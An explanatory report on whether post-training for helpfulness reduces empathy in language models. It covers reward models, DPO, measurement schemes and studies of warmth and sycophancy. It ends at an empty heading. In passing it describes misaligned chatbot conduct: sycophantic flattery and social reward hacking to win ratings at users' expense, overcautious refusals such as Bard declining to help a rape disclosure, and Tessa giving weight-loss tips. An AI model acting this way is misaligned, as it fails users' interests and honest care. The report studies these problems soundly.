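# Empathy in the training and evaluation of language models: does optimising for helpfulness cost relational alignment?

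## What empathy, helpfulness and relational alignment mean, and how models are trained for them

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer questions on subjects as different as tax forms and grief. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then shape how it replies in a second stage called post-training. The main aim of post-training has been helpfulness, meaning how well a reply serves the user's request. Developers mostly measure this by asking people, or other models, which of several replies they prefer. Some researchers argue that this aim reduces empathy and harms the relationship between the user and the model. Others have trained models to sound warmer and found that the models then made more mistakes. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly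 the result of authors using the same words differently.

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "I lost my job this morning. I'm scared and I don't know what to do first." A purely practical reply lists ten steps, such as claiming unemployment benefit, reading the severance agreement before signing it and finding out when the health cover ends. The steps are useful, but the reply doesn't acknowledge that the person is frightened. A purely comforting reply says that fear is natural and that everything will work out, which nobody can promise, and it doesn't suggest a first step. A combined reply acknowledges the shock in a sentence, suggests one task for today (claiming the benefit), leaves the rest for tomorrow and offers to go through the severance letter together. The fear changes the advice itself, because a frightened person can use one step more easily than ten.

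The comforting reply is a case of goal displacement, in which reassurance replaces the practical content the user asked for. The opposite happens when a user only wants to vent and the model gives unrequested advice. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark study of 18 models, calls this reverse displacement and records how often it occurs. The study concludes that sounding warm and meeting a request for empathy are separate trained capabilities.

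### The parts of empathy

Psychologists usually divide empathy into understanding another person's state, sharing it, and caring about it. Zaki (2020), in *Integrating Empathy and Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, calls these mentalizing, experience sharing and empathic concern. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, call much the same things cognitive, affective and motivated empathy. A debt adviser may understand a laid-off person's fear exactly without feeling it, while a friend may share the panic but be unable to help.

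In the studies that Zaki reviews, sharing other people's emotions and feeling concern for them are only weakly correlated across people. Concern predicts volunteering and charitable giving better than sharing does. Sharing also puts people in caring jobs at risk of burnout, while concern protects them from it.

Zaki's main argument is that people who care about someone often aim for something other than making them feel good. Relatives who confront a drinker, or a therapist who asks a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to touch a toilet seat, deliberately make someone feel worse for their own good. An empathetic reply can therefore be unwelcome. But Zaki also notes that well-meaning people give each other inflated praise, so good intentions do not rule out flattery.

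The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes a paper by the psychologist Mark Davis and coauthors, who complain that empathy researchers give one name to different processes and different names to the same process. They would prefer researchers to say "perspective taking" or "compassion" when that is what they mean. Definitions of empathy also differ in language technology, and Lahnala, Welch and colleagues found in *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling* that these differences significantly affect how well a model adapted to one empathy task performs on another.

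Schaich Borg and Read ask which capabilities a given use needs, rather than which definition of empathy is the true one. A system that answers medical questions has to phrase its answers so that patients take them in and feel able to ask more. An assistant for elderly people needs to be sensitive to each user's needs and vulnerabilities. Many clinicians believe that therapy patients must feel that someone cares about them, which is much harder for software to provide honestly.

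### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Felt empathy is whatever goes on inside the one who empathises. Expressed empathy is wording in a reply that shows understanding of and concern for the user's feelings, whether or not the writer feels anything. Perceived empathy is how far the recipient or a rater of the reply feels that the writer understands and cares.

Feeling empathy, expressing it and being perceived as empathic are distinct, even among humans. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2026) reports a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but systematically fail to put it into words. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong et al., 2026) finds that readers rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate the same text lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

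Something loosely similar to silent empathy occurs inside models. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activity. A probe at the eleventh layer identified the emotion in the user's message with 63.6% accuracy. The model's replies only partly preserved that emotion, and the loss was largest for negative emotions. This result has no bearing on whether the model feels anything.

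Most research on models deals with expressed and perceived empathy because, as *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains, the usual psychological measure doesn't suit chatbots. Psychologists usually ask people to agree or disagree with statements about themselves, and nobody can meaningfully interview a chatbot about its traits. *SENSE-7* instead turns the three parts of empathy into seven things that a user can observe: understanding of the user's emotions, understanding of the user's perspective, appropriateness of the response, support, interest, continuity with what came before, and fit with the wider context. *LLMs Should Incorporate Explicit Mechanisms for Human Empathy* (You, Huang and Yu, 2026) also defines empathy as observable behaviour: modelling and responding to a person's perspective while preserving its intention, affect and context. It traces four recurring failures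 to do this to current training practice.

Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, but they did not dismiss all of it for that reason.

### Warmth, politeness and sycophancy

Warmth is the degree to which a reply leads people to infer friendly intent. This definition comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, who took it from research on how people judge strangers. They trained for warmth by increasing expressions of empathy, words like "we", informal language and validation. A reply can have all of these stylistic features without any grasp of the user's situation. Politeness is narrower still and consists of the forms that keep a remark from giving offence.

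Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. If the laid-off person adds, "I'm going to sign the severance agreement tonight, just to get it over with," a sycophantic reply would praise the decision, while an empathetic one would acknowledge the wish to be done with it and still urge the person to read the document first.

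Sycophancy can be defined exactly for factual questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement when the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, even though it answers correctly when the question is worded neutrally. This excludes cases where the model doesn't know the answer. The study treats praise of the user as a separate behaviour.

There is rarely a correct answer to check a model's personal advice against. *ELEPHANT* (2025) therefore defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value that people derive from their self-image. It gives expressions of empathy as one example of how a model might do this. If a measure counts sympathetic phrases without specifying how much sympathy is excessive, it will link empathy to sycophancy by definition.

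*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes empathy, which aims to understand, from sycophancy, which aims to please. This distinction works for people, who can be asked about their motives, but it is less useful for models because, as the paper acknowledges, their sycophancy comes from what developers optimised and involves no calculated self-interest. Wording is not enough to tell the two apart either. According to *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), validation and reflective paraphrase can support a user in one context and reinforce a mistaken belief in another. The workable test is whether the reply takes account of the facts and the user's interests. Some replies pass this test while being kind, as *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found relatively high levels of emotional support in replies that disagreed with the user.

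### Relational alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what it ought to do. In this report, relational alignment means how well a model's conduct towards a user over time serves that person's trust, needs and interests, beyond the task at hand. The term has no settled definition, and some writers use it for the trust a system earns by remembering corrections and repairing its mistakes. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) starts from social roles and sorts relationship norms by function, such as care, transaction or hierarchy.

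The most developed version of relational alignment is socioaffective alignment. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as aligning AI systems with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological world influence each other. Ordinary alignment research tends to treat a person's goals as fixed in advance. Kirk and colleagues argue that in a long relationship, the system affects both what the user wants and how the user judges the system, so what the system should be aligned with changes during training or use.

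They call the characteristic failure social reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the task's purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean. In social reward hacking, a system uses social and relational cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being, whether or not anyone intends it.

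If the laid-off person comes back every evening for two months, the dilemmas Kirk and colleagues describe become practical questions. Should the chatbot soothe the person or push them to send out applications? If they settle on a new career, how much of that choice is their own? Do the conversations make it easier to talk to a partner or friend, or do they replace those talks? We cannot answer these questions by rating single replies. Kirk and colleagues' argument is conceptual, supported by scattered cases, and they note that much of the research on human-computer interaction is based on single sessions.

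### How post-training works, and where empathy could enter

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect messages paired with good replies and adjust the model's parameters to make each word of those replies more probable. The model learns empathy from these examples, so if the people who write them answer distress with bullet points, the model will too. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models this way on real conversations, after rewriting each model reply in a warmer style while trying to keep its content.

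The next stage of training uses preference ratings. Raters see two or more replies to the same message and pick the better one, usually under written guidelines. Guidelines that mention only accuracy and completeness favour the ten-step list. If raters must also consider whether the reply suits a frightened person, they may prefer the combined reply. Raters can also reward the wrong qualities, such as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust, although talking to it made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

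Ratings are slow and costly, so developers train a reward model to predict them. It gives each reply a score r, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The training data records only the choices and not the reasons for them, so the reward model may learn to favour a surface feature that was common in the preferred replies, such as length or a sympathetic opening line.

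Developers can add a separate empathy score to the reward, and its weight strongly affects how replies rank. In an invented example, the practical reply scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for empathy, the comforting reply scores 2 and 8, and the combined reply scores 7 and 7. With no weight on empathy, the practical reply ranks first by one point. With a weight of one half, the totals are 9, 6 and 10.5, so the combined reply ranks first. With a weight of two, the combined reply still ranks first, but the comforting reply, which contains no help, outscores the practical one by 18 to 12.

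In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own replies, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. Most set-ups also penalise drifting far from the starting model. Two algorithms are common:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each reply's reward with the reward that a second network, the critic, had predicted, and makes replies that beat the prediction more likely. It limits the size of each update, so that one batch of replies cannot pull the model far off course.
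- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic: the model writes several replies to the same message, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's spread. Replies above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

In both, the model learns empathy through the reward. But with GRPO, an empathy score gives the model nothing to learn from if every reply in the group is equally cold.

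Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked better. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. It doesn't need a reward model or a cycle of writing and scoring replies. To train for empathy, researchers mark the more empathetic reply as better. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to improve the empathy of replies written by humans, then trained a much smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the results. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by DPO did consistently better than SFT alone.

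A judge model is a language model that grades replies against written criteria. It can replace human raters, supply the reward during RL, or test the finished model. A developer can include empathy in the criteria, for instance by asking whether the reply recognises the user's fear and still gives a first step. The judge's own preferences also affect the grades, so a developer who uses one judge for both training and testing may measure little more than the model's agreement with that judge.

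Any of these steps can include empathy, but *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) suggests that fixed examples and rankings capture it poorly because it depends on context and changes over a conversation.

### Two questions that need different experiments

Whether training for helpfulness lowers empathy is a separate question from whether training for empathy or warmth lowers accuracy. To test the first, researchers would train a model on ordinary preference data and compare its empathy before and after. To test the second, they would train a model for empathy or warmth and test its factual knowledge. Either effect could occur without the other. Helpfulness training might neglect empathy simply because nobody scored it, in which case adding empathy to the reward could repair the loss with few drawbacks. Or ordinary training might leave empathy intact while a heavy push for warmth damages accuracy.

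Either answer can also mislead about the cause. Strictly speaking, a trade-off is a loss that remains even with the best available training. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute their warmer models' errors to warmth itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) instead blame distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the tasks used to test it. They report that even fine-tuning with a neutral tone makes models less reliable.

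## The argument that training for helpfulness erodes empathy

A position paper by You and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 makes this charge directly. They argue that in the high-stakes settings where people now use language models, correct and fluent output isn't enough; it must also preserve the perspective of the person it concerns. They say current models systematically fail to do this, even when they comply with policy and are well aligned by the usual standards. They call these failures "structural consequences" of current training and alignment practices, but the evidence for that causal claim is weaker than the evidence that the failures occur.

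### Empathy as fidelity to a person's perspective

The paper defines empathy as preserving a person's intention, affect and context, which covers much more than consolation. A translation or a news summary can fail to do this. So can an exaggerated reply, since gushing over a mild disappointment distorts the person's state as much as responding flatly to grief does. You et al. name four recurring failures: sentiment attenuation, empathic granularity mismatch, conflict avoidance and linguistic distancing. Invented examples make them easier to tell apart.

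Sentiment attenuation weakens the emotion in the original text. A news report reads, "Residents wept with rage as the council voted to close the town's only hospital," and a model summarises it as, "Residents expressed disappointment at the vote to close the town's only hospital." The summary keeps every fact about the vote, but its readers would badly misjudge the town's mood.

An empathic granularity mismatch occurs when a reply addresses a feeling at the wrong level of detail. Someone tells a counselling chatbot, "My brother died in March, and I can't forgive myself for letting his last call go to voicemail." The model replies that losing a loved one is hard and that grief takes time, which would suit any bereavement. The person wrote about guilt over one missed call, and a closer reply would start with that guilt.

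A model can avoid conflict on a user's behalf. For example, a tenant asks for help with a letter that says, "You've ignored the mould for eight months and my daughter now needs an inhaler. Fix it by Friday or I go to the council." The model rewrites it as, "I wanted to follow up about the mould and would appreciate an update at your convenience." The new letter is more polite but much less likely to get the wall repaired. Finally, linguistic distancing replaces personal wording with impersonal wording. In a translated novel, a child's "Mum, why did you leave us?" becomes "Mother, for what reason did you depart from the family?"

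The paper also sorts the failures by three dimensions of empathy (cognitive, cultural and relational) to explain how they appear in different tasks. On a plain reading of those terms, the voicemail reply is a cognitive failure, because it misses what the person is thinking. The letter is a relational failure, because it puts the tenant in a deferential position that the tenant didn't choose. The translation might be a cultural failure if the child's word for "mother" is affectionate in one language and its dictionary equivalent is stiff in the other. Psychologists usually divide empathy into understanding, sharing and caring, with no separate category for culture, but there is some reason to add one. *Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci, 2026) cites research finding that most models produce an "English" style of empathy, which differs significantly from the style common in Chinese discourse. *Prioritizing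 Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy* (Anvari and Wehbe, 2026) cites a test in which models' empathy scores were 2 to 13% lower for Black users than for other groups.

You et al. report that strong benchmark performance can mask these distortions. The hospital summary, for example, would get full marks on a test of factual accuracy. They therefore want developers to include empathy explicitly in training objectives, benchmarks and training signals. A developer could, for instance, add a reward term for preserving the strength of the original emotion, test models by comparing the emotion in the source text and the output, and ask raters to choose the reply that better fits what the person said.

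The definition is more practical than asking whether a reply feels caring, because summaries, translations and edits can be compared with an original. It works less well for advice. A panicking user may need a calm reply, and the relatives in Zaki's example who confront a drinker are trying to change the drinker's state of mind. The model has to recognise the panic accurately, but fidelity alone doesn't determine how much of it the reply should convey.

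### How far other studies bear out the four failures

An independent study also found sentiment attenuation. Xu, Zhu and colleagues gave four models (Gemma, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude) discussions of climate change from Twitter and Reddit, and had them continue a post or respond to it. The output stayed on topic, but all four models weakened negative emotions and often shifted them towards neutral or positive ones. The models' text was less intense than what people had written, and more often neutral and rational in tone.

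Editing gives a more mixed result. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The revisions roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language. The models therefore amplified emotional language instead of weakening it, but their edits weren't faithful to the originals either. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar of one essay, reversed the student's reason and softened the conclusion. The student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and that America wasn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

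Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with a model available. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. That looks like conflict avoidance, but participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about money may have handed over more of the writing.

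The argument also has to account for the fact that readers often rate models' text as more empathic than people's. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) concludes that models have learned a template for expressing empathy and apply it consistently, although they refer back to what the person said. High ratings are compatible with the charge of systematic failure if the two concern different things. A rater who sees one well-made reply may find it caring. The complaint about the voicemail reply is that it fits many other people equally well, which a rater who reads it once has little chance to notice.

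The starkest examples of distance come from older models. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, sent Google's Bard the message "I was raped" five times in 2023, and each time it answered that it was only a language model, or a text-based AI, and couldn't help. They also gave GPT-4 a Reddit post by a 21-year-old who saw no point in making an effort any more, and told it to be empathetic. Of 65 replies, 51 were identical: an apology, a statement that the model couldn't provide the help needed, and a suggestion to talk to a professional or someone trusted. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the replies show what post-training could do in 2023 but are weak evidence about current products.

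### Why finished models cannot reveal the cause

Suppose a released model scores 3 out of 10 for empathy and careful human writers score 7. If the model scored 6 before helpfulness training, the training eroded its empathy. If it scored 3, the training had no effect, and if it scored 1, the training improved its empathy, though not to the human level. An audit of the finished model gives the same result in all three cases, so it can support the claim that models "systematically fail" at empathy, but not the claim that helpfulness training erodes it. The second claim also requires a measurement from before the training.

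Even a measured drop in empathy might not be due to training for helpfulness. Post-training also aims to keep the model within the developer's content policies. Cuadra and colleagues connect the deflecting replies to this kind of fine-tuning, in which human reviewers correct outputs that might break policy, and suggest that it also restricts the model on nearby subjects where users need help. If they are right, the cold reply to "I was raped" came from caution. The reply was also unhelpful, so it is poor evidence that training for helpfulness reduces empathy. However, they too studied finished models, and they call fine-tuning only a possible cause of some of the refusals.

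Alignment training doesn't seem to destroy a model's grasp of what a user feels. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), models already encode emotion in text after pre-training, and alignment training reorganises that information without removing it. The reorganised form is better for matching the same emotion across different contexts. If alignment training does erode empathy, it more likely does so in what the model writes. This would fit the partial loss of emotion between encoding and reply reported in *From Encoding to Generation*.

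Supporting a causal claim requires measuring the same model before and after a known change. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) has this design, though it deals with the frustration a Gemma model expresses in its own replies, not with empathy for users. DPO on numeric puzzles alone cut the share of highly frustrated replies from an average of 35% to 0.3%, and the drop extended to text questions. Scores on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, did not deteriorate. Narrow training can therefore change how much emotion a model expresses on tasks outside its training data without impairing its emotional understanding. Helpfulness training could have a similar side effect on empathy. A before-and-after test of helpfulness training would also need a second copy of the model, given the same amount of training on data chosen for some other quality, to separate the effect of helpfulness from the effect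 of further training.

### Four replies and three explanations

Suppose a user writes that their mother has just had a diagnosis of dementia and asks what to do about her money. A developer scores possible replies from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for empathy, and ranks them by

total = helpfulness + w × empathy

where w is the weight on empathy. Reply A covers everything, from powers of attorney to bank mandates, in the tone of a leaflet. Reply B is kinder and omits a step. Reply C is mostly consolation with one practical pointer. The scores, like the replies, are invented.

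| Reply | Helpfulness | Empathy | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 29 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 32 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 30 |

With D set aside for now, the winner depends on the weight, as in the job-loss example. A wins below 0.25, B wins between 0.25 and 1.5, and C wins above 1.5. Every gain in empathy among these three replies reduces helpfulness, so a developer who looked only at them would conclude that the two qualities conflict.

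Reply D contains all of A's information. It also recognises that the user is frightened and short of time, and it puts the power of attorney first because the mother can sign one only while she still understands it. D matches A on helpfulness and beats it on empathy, so it scores higher whenever empathy has a positive weight. If that weight is zero, the two tie, and a model that usually writes like A will go on doing so because the reward doesn't favour D. The model then leaves out empathy that it could have included without being less helpful.

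Some conflict remains even with D. Once w passes 2, C overtakes D, and moving from D to C loses four points of helpfulness for a gain of two in empathy. A model could therefore gain empathy up to a point without losing helpfulness, but further gains would reduce it. The warmth training of Ibrahim and colleagues may have pushed models past that point, in which case their result would be compatible with an earlier gain in empathy that didn't reduce helpfulness.

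The example separates three explanations for a model that keeps producing A.

- **A real trade-off.** Replies like D don't exist, or no available training can get a model to write them reliably. Changing the weights only moves the model between A, B and C.
- **An objective left out.** The model can write D and sometimes does, but the reward gives it no credit for the difference. Adding an empathy score should then raise empathy without lowering helpfulness.
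- **A side effect of the training data.** D is possible, but the examples and candidate replies used in training hardly ever include one. A new empathy score has little to work on until the data changes, and better data might help even with the old reward.

The strictest form of the trade-off is implausible, because D differs from A only in acknowledging the user's situation and putting the content in a better order. In *Expecting Empathy*, Wang and Juan (2026) describe "decision support under stress", a kind of exchange between a plain request for help and an emotional disclosure, in which someone faces a consequential choice while struggling emotionally. They hypothesise that this situation calls for as much empathy as an emotional disclosure alone, and for practical content as well. If so, it requires replies like D. Training a given model to write such replies could still make it worse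 at something else, since training changes the whole model.

The omission explanation depends on what developers' ratings contain. The example puts helpfulness and empathy in separate columns, but a rater choosing between two replies judges them together and can reward a sympathetic tone that the guidelines don't require. Ordinary preference training may therefore have always given perceived empathy a positive weight, which would be consistent with the template being well liked. It probably doesn't check whether the sympathy suits the particular person. The explicit objective proposed by You and colleagues is meant to address this, but it works only if the empathy score distinguishes D from a reply with a sympathetic first line.

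The most fully developed case for the data explanation concerns emotional tone. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO to write at a requested level of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated), each on a scale from −1 to +1. They then raised the requested level step by step and used a separate model to score the emotion in the replies. The gain is the slope of the achieved level against the requested level. A gain of 1 means that the replies move exactly as far as requested, and 0 means that the request has no effect. The gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. The direction was nearly always right, with a correlation of 0.94 between requested and achieved valence, so correlation alone would not have shown that the replies moved much less than requested.

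Kim and Khalid traced the shortfall to the candidate replies used in training. They sampled several replies from the model for each prompt and marked the one closer to the target as better. But even the most extreme candidate for each prompt had an average valence of only about 0.22 in either direction, and DPO can't favour a strongly emotional reply if there isn't one in the pair. When they spread the targets evenly over the scale and drew a larger and more varied set of 16 candidates, without changing the training formula, the valence gain rose to 0.40, and to 0.44 on another model, Qwen3-8B. Given a headline about a breakthrough in autism research and a strongly positive target, the first version's reply included the phrase "a very encouraging development", while the second version's included "thrilled to hear".

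This is good evidence that data can flatten emotion when the objective explicitly calls for it. It is weaker evidence that helpfulness training isn't to blame. The candidates came from an Instruct model that its developer had already post-trained, so earlier preference training may have made them so bland. The experiment also changed the targets, the sampling and the number of candidates at the same time, used no human readers, and hardly affected arousal on Llama. Strong emotion on request also isn't the same as empathy, since a frightened person seldom wants a thrilled or terrified reply.

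### Whether models should display empathy at all

Even if training does suppress empathy, it doesn't follow that developers should restore it. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) argue in favour of empathic models in *In praise of empathic AI*. They ask how a model's expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them, and set aside whether the model can really empathise. People who feel understood and cared for may benefit even when they believe the empathy is simulated, much as viewers become attached to a character in a television series. People also disclose more to software because they worry less about being judged. In the team's informal tests, ChatGPT did not tire, avoid strangers or favour one ethnic or religious group over another, all of which human empathisers do.

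Inzlicht and colleagues qualify their praise. They call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy such a system without telling users what it is. They also worry that people might come to find ordinary human sympathy grudging by comparison, and that unconditional empathy could validate someone's wish to exploit a partner. Their evidence for the benefits was thin at the time. In the best-known study they cite, health professionals, rather than the patients who had asked the questions, read the exchanges and preferred ChatGPT's bedside manner to that of doctors.

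Cuadra and colleagues object more strongly to deception. They write that a chatbot "displays" empathy rather than "expresses" it, because expressing something means conveying an inner state. They worry that people respond to the display as if it were real empathy, and that a company can repeat it across millions of conversations. They also tested the effect of instructing a model to be empathetic. GPT-3.5 normally condemned Nazism when a user who felt hopeless mentioned being a Nazi. With the instruction, it offered the same user sympathy and no condemnation. It also praised the courage of an anti-Muslim user about as warmly as it praised that of a Muslim user. Labelling the chatbot as an AI would not have corrected either reply, so the disclosure that Inzlicht and colleagues ask for addresses only part of the problem.

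Empathic models may also harm people outside the conversation. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that kindness in relationships depends on exchanging empathy, and that people who always have a compassionate model available will both seek less empathy from others and give less. The paper acknowledges that turning to a model is appealing, because asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition and the friend often responds with unwanted advice. Its claim is a prediction, and testing it would require studying people's relationships over time.

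Anvari and Wehbe see maximal empathy itself as the danger. A therapist's empathy is partly a tool for challenging distorted thinking. They argue that a model trained to be useful and polite tends to agree instead, and may endorse a delusion or miss the signs of a crisis. Their example is Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders that began giving weight-loss tips after its operators added generative AI. They read this as an apparent attempt to support users' goals, though a model repeating the dieting advice common in its training text would have produced much the same tips. They want developers to aim for "therapeutic alignment", which includes constructive confrontation, replies grounded in clinical manuals and a route to a human clinician. They also want systems judged by the accuracy of their referrals rather than by users' empathy ratings.

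Anvari and Wehbe find too much empathy where You and colleagues find too little, but both groups blame current training and object to a model that won't disagree. You and colleagues list conflict avoidance as a failure of empathy, while Anvari and Wehbe treat constant agreement as the result of maximising empathy. Much of the dispute goes away if empathy means responding accurately to the person rather than pleasantly. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about whether anyone can write a reward for accurate responses without getting merely pleasant ones.

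Branch and Covaci argue that the right amount of empathy depends on the setting. They gave the same three messages to two versions of GPT-5.2, one told to be warm and one told to be neutral and procedural. To a person in a suicidal crisis, the warm version wrote "I can stay with you in this conversation", which might keep the person talking but suggests a companionship that ends with the session. When a confused user took the chatbot for their daughter, both versions corrected the mistake, but the warm one went on offering company, and someone with dementia might respond to the warmth and forget the correction. When a public body's chatbot expresses regret about a rejected application, it seems to side with the applicant against the institution it represents. Branch and Covaci propose that a reply should not imply more of a relationship than the system can deliver. They analysed only the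 text of the replies and did not test them on users.

*Silent Connection* (Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and questions whether empathy is a property of the output at all. It describes empathy as a practice of care that sometimes means saying less, so that an overwhelmed person has time to think. Because users tend to take a chatbot's silence for a fault, the paper proposes that the chatbot give a short cue such as "take your time, I'm here", let the user set the pace, and stop holding back when there are signs of danger. This would be hard to capture with a reward that scores the wording of each reply. Such a reward could compare A with D, but it would also have to score a one-line reply with no advice higher for some users, at some moments.

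## How empathy is measured, and how far the scores can be trusted

Anyone who wants to reward empathy, or to show that other training reduced it, needs a way to score replies. The available measures differ most in who does the judging. The judge can be an outside coder, the model itself, a second model or the person who received the reply, and these judges often disagree about the same exchange.

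### From matching tone to coding replies

For a long time, researchers in language technology measured something much narrower than empathy. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 48 papers and found that 28 of them had no definition of empathy, a vague one, or one that readers had to infer. Many researchers built systems that recognised a user's emotion and answered in a matching tone, and counted the match as empathy. Nineteen papers relied on a single rating of emotional empathy, and only eight used several items that also covered understanding. Even among the 17 papers that drew their definition from psychological theory, six used only the single emotional rating.

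Lahnala and colleagues use an exchange from motivational interviewing, a counselling method for helping people change their habits, to show what such a rating misses. A patient who has had a heart attack admits that it makes little sense to avoid activity for fear of another one. The interviewer compares this to staying away from people to avoid loneliness. The patient agrees and starts talking about gradually doing more. The remark works because the interviewer understood the patient's reasoning, but it has no sympathetic wording and doesn't mirror the patient's fear, so a tone-matching measure would probably give it a low score.

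*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) introduced EPITOME, a coding scheme that separates understanding from emotion. It was developed with clinical psychologists for written exchanges between people seeking and offering support online. Coders look for three things in a reply. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations convey an inferred understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences. Explorations try to find out about feelings and experiences that the person hasn't mentioned. Coders score each one 0 if it is absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong.

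Suppose someone writes, "We moved Dad into a care home on Monday. I keep driving past his house." A stranger sends back three sentences, which a coder might score like this:

| Sentence in the reply | EPITOME code | Score | A version that would score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel so sad for you both." | Emotional reaction | 2 | "It'll all work out." |
| "You must feel guilty about leaving him there." | Interpretation | 2 | "I know what you mean." |
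| "Are you worried that he's lonely?" | Exploration | 2 | "How did it go?" |

The reply gets full marks. But the person who wrote the message may mainly feel relieved, in which case the reply's second sentence is wrong and possibly hurtful. EPITOME scores can't show this, because an outside coder judges only the wording and nobody asks the person who wrote the message. EPITOME also has no code for practical help, so adding good advice on settling a parent into a home would not change the score.

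Software that imitates the coders may be even less sensitive to the situation. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models predicting empathy levels tend to ignore what the support seeker wrote. Such a classifier would give the reply about the care home much the same score under a message about a broken phone.

### Asking models about themselves

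In 2024, Williams and Rosman gave 11 models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, a standard self-report measure (*Heartificial Intelligence*, 2025). GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, and five other models scored 0. Psychology students in an earlier study scored about 44.5. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have much less affective empathy than people.

The scores of zero are suspicious. The questionnaire has 16 items, each worth up to four points, and half of them describe a lack of empathy, so agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that answered "never" to everything would get 32 points. To get 0, it would have to say that it is always callous and never kind, which would be an odd way for a chatbot to describe itself. Some of the models may have scored zero because they declined to answer or didn't follow the format. Even valid answers mostly reflect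 how developers have trained a model to talk about itself. Developers could raise the score by training the model to claim feelings, without changing how it replies to people in distress.

Ability tests avoid this problem because they have correct answers. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding describes an event and asks what the person involved is likely to feel. GPT-4o got 80% of the items right, compared with 71% for psychology students in Sydney. It also got full marks on stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, but the best human group in that comparison was made up of eight-year-olds. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* describes five ability tests that a Swiss team gave to six models. The models beat the human average, according to the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do*.

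These tests reflect their designers' view of what a typical person would feel or ought to do. A high score shows that a model can pick the right answer from a list, but not that it will use this knowledge when it writes to someone. *From Encoding to Generation* reports that emotional information is lost between encoding and reply, which suggests that the model sometimes won't use it.

### Judge models and the people they stand in for

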